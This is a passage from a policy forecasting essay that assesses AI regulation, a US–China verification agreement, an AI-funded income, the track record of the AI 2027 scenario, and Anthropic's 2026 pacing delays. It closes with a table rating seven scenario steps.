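Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects for strict rules. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judges strong legislation much more likely than before, but President Trump would still have to sign it. He disagreed with Amodei's call for AI companies to slow down together, which suggests he has little interest in requiring them to. If he vetoes a bill, its supporters get another chance when a new president takes office in January 2029.

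According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and Amodei also opposes a broad override. This possible obstacle therefore looks smaller than it might have been, since Congress and at least one leading company don't have to settle the issue first.

Even a law passed quickly might come too late for the step it is meant to control. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the act became law in early January 2027, they would start around July 2028. According to the November forecasts, AI would probably have automated AI research by then.

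### Verification and an agreement with China

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the July letter that encouraged Kokotajlo. In it, 1,224 employees of AI companies said that the tools for slowing down together are missing and asked the American government to help develop them. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress agree that the government should prepare now, with measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Neither gives a date by which the tools would be ready, and dated forecasts for verification equipment seem to be very rare.

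METR's visit to Anthropic gives some idea of what human inspectors can learn without new equipment. METR had 11 weeks, a cooperative company, interviews with staff, and data on training, computing power and unreleased models, but still couldn't tell whether progress was 1.3 or 3 times its former speed. Treaty inspectors would often have a simpler question to answer, such as whether a forbidden training run had taken place, but they would be inspecting a rival with something to hide.

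METR also raised a problem for any treaty that restricts only large training runs. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it thinks most of the acceleration came from using finished models in research. If so, inspectors would also need to know what those models were doing. Kokotajlo's proposed cap on research compute targets this use, but inspectors could not enforce it by counting chips alone.

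Few published forecasts give the probability of an agreement itself. One is Plan A's own estimate of 5–20% for the plan or something like it. In a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70% of respondents believed that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent by 2035. Only 9% thought an accident would have minimal effect. These answers do not show how likely respondents considered a treaty or an accident to be.

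LEAP asked experts how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance of its coming by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. A scenario in which such a disaster brings about a treaty before 2030 therefore depends on an event that LEAP's experts consider fairly unlikely by then. A less destructive incident might be enough, but that is harder to forecast because nobody knows how much alarm it would take to produce a treaty.

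China's top diplomat said in June that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor. The plan is compatible with a later agreement but doesn't commit China to limits or inspections.

Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks an agreement is still needed, because making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would have developers pause before negotiations begin, partly to show China that America is serious. This resembles the order that begins with domestic rules, but a pause is an even larger first step.

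### An income paid for by AI

No one seems to have published a forecast with a clear question and a date for a general income payment funded by AI. *AI 2040* gives a date and an amount for its dividend, but both are part of a recommendation and depend on the agreement, the permits and extraordinary growth.

AI companies' revenue would have to grow a great deal before it could fund even modest payments to every American adult. Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 270 million adults would cost $270 billion. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) puts annualised revenue in spring 2026 at a little over $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic. Even if the government had taken all of that revenue, it would have covered only about a sixth of the payments.

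The amount could grow quickly. The August timelines update uses a central estimate of five- to sevenfold annual growth in the leading company's revenue. If both companies grew sixfold, their combined revenue would reach $270 billion in about a year. But governments usually tax profits, and AI companies spend heavily on chips, so the taxable amount would be far smaller. Congress would also have to pass both the tax and the payment. It could fund a payment from other taxes sooner if job losses forced it to, but that would be a different step.

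### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* is one of the few AI scenarios with enough dated predictions to grade. Its writers did most of the grading, which helps with the technical details but means they judged their own work. The table groups the predictions by kind, using results from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and the August timelines update.

| Kind | Prediction | Result |
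|---|---|---|
| Technical | 85% on a standard coding benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Technical | Coding agents speed up work while remaining unreliable | Broadly correct |
| Technical | The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | A lead of 0–2 months |
| Economic | The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Economic | The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
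| Political | China pools its AI projects and gives priority to compute by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Political | The public pays much more attention to AI | No change in the chosen survey; the largest error |

The February estimate of about two-thirds of the scenario's pace came from averaging the quantitative predictions by category. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and the project did not want compute to dominate the result.

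A changed starting point distorts the grade for research speedup. After publication, the team lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers in early 2025. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was the main reason for the very low score, and that the rate of change had been much less disappointing.

In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that the AI-driven speedup at Anthropic was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's own formula would put Anthropic only about two months ahead. Hardware accounts for half of normal progress, so a total speedup of 1.7 requires a research multiplier of 2.4. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 a month or two later.

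METR's range makes the grade even less certain. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI again accounts for 80% of the gain, the multiplier is about 1.5, the scenario's level in early 2026. If progress is three times as fast, the multiplier is 4.2, slightly above the scenario's level in March 2027. Anthropic could therefore be anywhere from most of a year behind the scenario to several months ahead of it.

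Forecasters at FutureSearch (2026) had studied the team's models before publication and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, they found that many of the scenario's predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own forecasts toward FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, then toward earlier dates again in early 2026.

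The scenario's political predictions have done worse so far, and fewer of them can be graded. The most important political steps, such as the White House's response to the theft and the refusal of a treaty, come in 2027, so nobody can grade them yet. One of the errors about public attention may also be due to the measure used. In the August update, the team concedes that AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier, even though the survey it had chosen shows no change. Outside politics itself, one of the scenario's authors has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

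*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay about a race to superintelligence, has a similar record. The two-year scorecard credits it with strong progress in coding agents, but AI revenue is well behind its forecast. The formal government AGI project it expected by 2027 or 2028 doesn't exist yet, though that deadline hasn't passed either. Both works have earned their good grades so far mostly for capability, which is little evidence of whether the political steps will follow in the order described.

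### The order of events in 2026

In *AI 2027*, the public becomes seriously alarmed after AI surpasses human researchers. The actual response began earlier. People still directed AI research when the export-control directive came in June, the employees' letter in July and Amodei's first call for a slowdown on 12 September.

Voters acted next, deciding 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November, according to the CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026). On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Local restrictions and a change of control in Congress thus came before any binding federal law on frontier AI, apart from the directive.

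Opponents of data centres objected mainly to electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so a legislator could satisfy them with cheaper power without restricting AI research. Transformer judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The votes may still lower a barrier to federal law by showing politicians that voters care about AI, but they don't give regulators practice in assessing models.

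Anthropic then acted without waiting for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research better ones.

These steps would delay AI development only slightly. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research continues. Gould and Bostock, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), used the project's forecasting model to test the waiting periods. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous AI system, which is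 only slightly worse.

Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. In the model, a 60-day wait produces 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, and longer waits produce less per day, so gaining a full year would need a wait of at least 174 days per AI model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise so inadequate that it nearly makes him speechless. The promise might be worth more than its direct effect as a step toward a law, if regulators could learn from Anthropic how to check such a rule. But it could also delay one. Some LEAP forecasters expect government restrictions to come late because voluntary restraint takes their place.

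The steps that came first in 2026 needed the agreement of only one administration, town or company. A federal law needs the agreement of both houses and usually the president, and a treaty also needs that of a rival state. This is only one year's evidence, and the easier steps may have come first because they were easier, without helping to bring about the harder ones.

The capability forecasts can't be placed directly on the same timeline as the political ones, because since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. A writer who includes an effective law in 2028 has to either move the later capability steps back or leave them in 2027 and explain how politics could catch up afterwards.

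### Where the seven steps stand

In the table, "plausible" means at least a one-in-five chance by the end of 2029. The author chose that cut-off and most of the placements. The last column shows which placements are based on published estimates.

| Step and threshold | Position in December 2026 | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of AI research: AI does the work with little or no human labour | Under way | AI probably accounts for most of Anthropic's speedup, but people still direct the research | METR's estimate |
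| Binding American law: federal limits or licensing for frontier models are in force | Plausible by 2029 | Three proposals and a new Congress; a new president in 2029 if this one refuses to sign | Author's judgement |
| Large job losses: AI adds two percentage points to unemployment | Plausible by 2029 | The capability may arrive by 2028, but output per hour shows no large replacement yet | Author's judgement |
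| Working verification technology: inspectors find a hidden training run in a joint trial | Plausible by 2029 | Perhaps one or two years' work, which AI companies' employees support; it still needs money and Chinese participation | Author's judgement |
| Verified US–China agreement: both governments have signed and inspections have begun | Depends on an unmet prerequisite | Both governments must want limits and accept a way of checking them | Author's judgement, close to the 5–20% for Plan A or something like it |
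| General AI-funded income: every adult receives a regular payment | Depends on an unmet prerequisite | Taxable AI profits must be far larger, and Congress must agree to share them | Author's judgement |
| Economy run largely by robots: robots do most physical work | Depends on an unmet prerequisite | Robots must become much more dexterous, and factories must make them by the tens of millions | Author's judgement; Metaculus forecasts only a low price |
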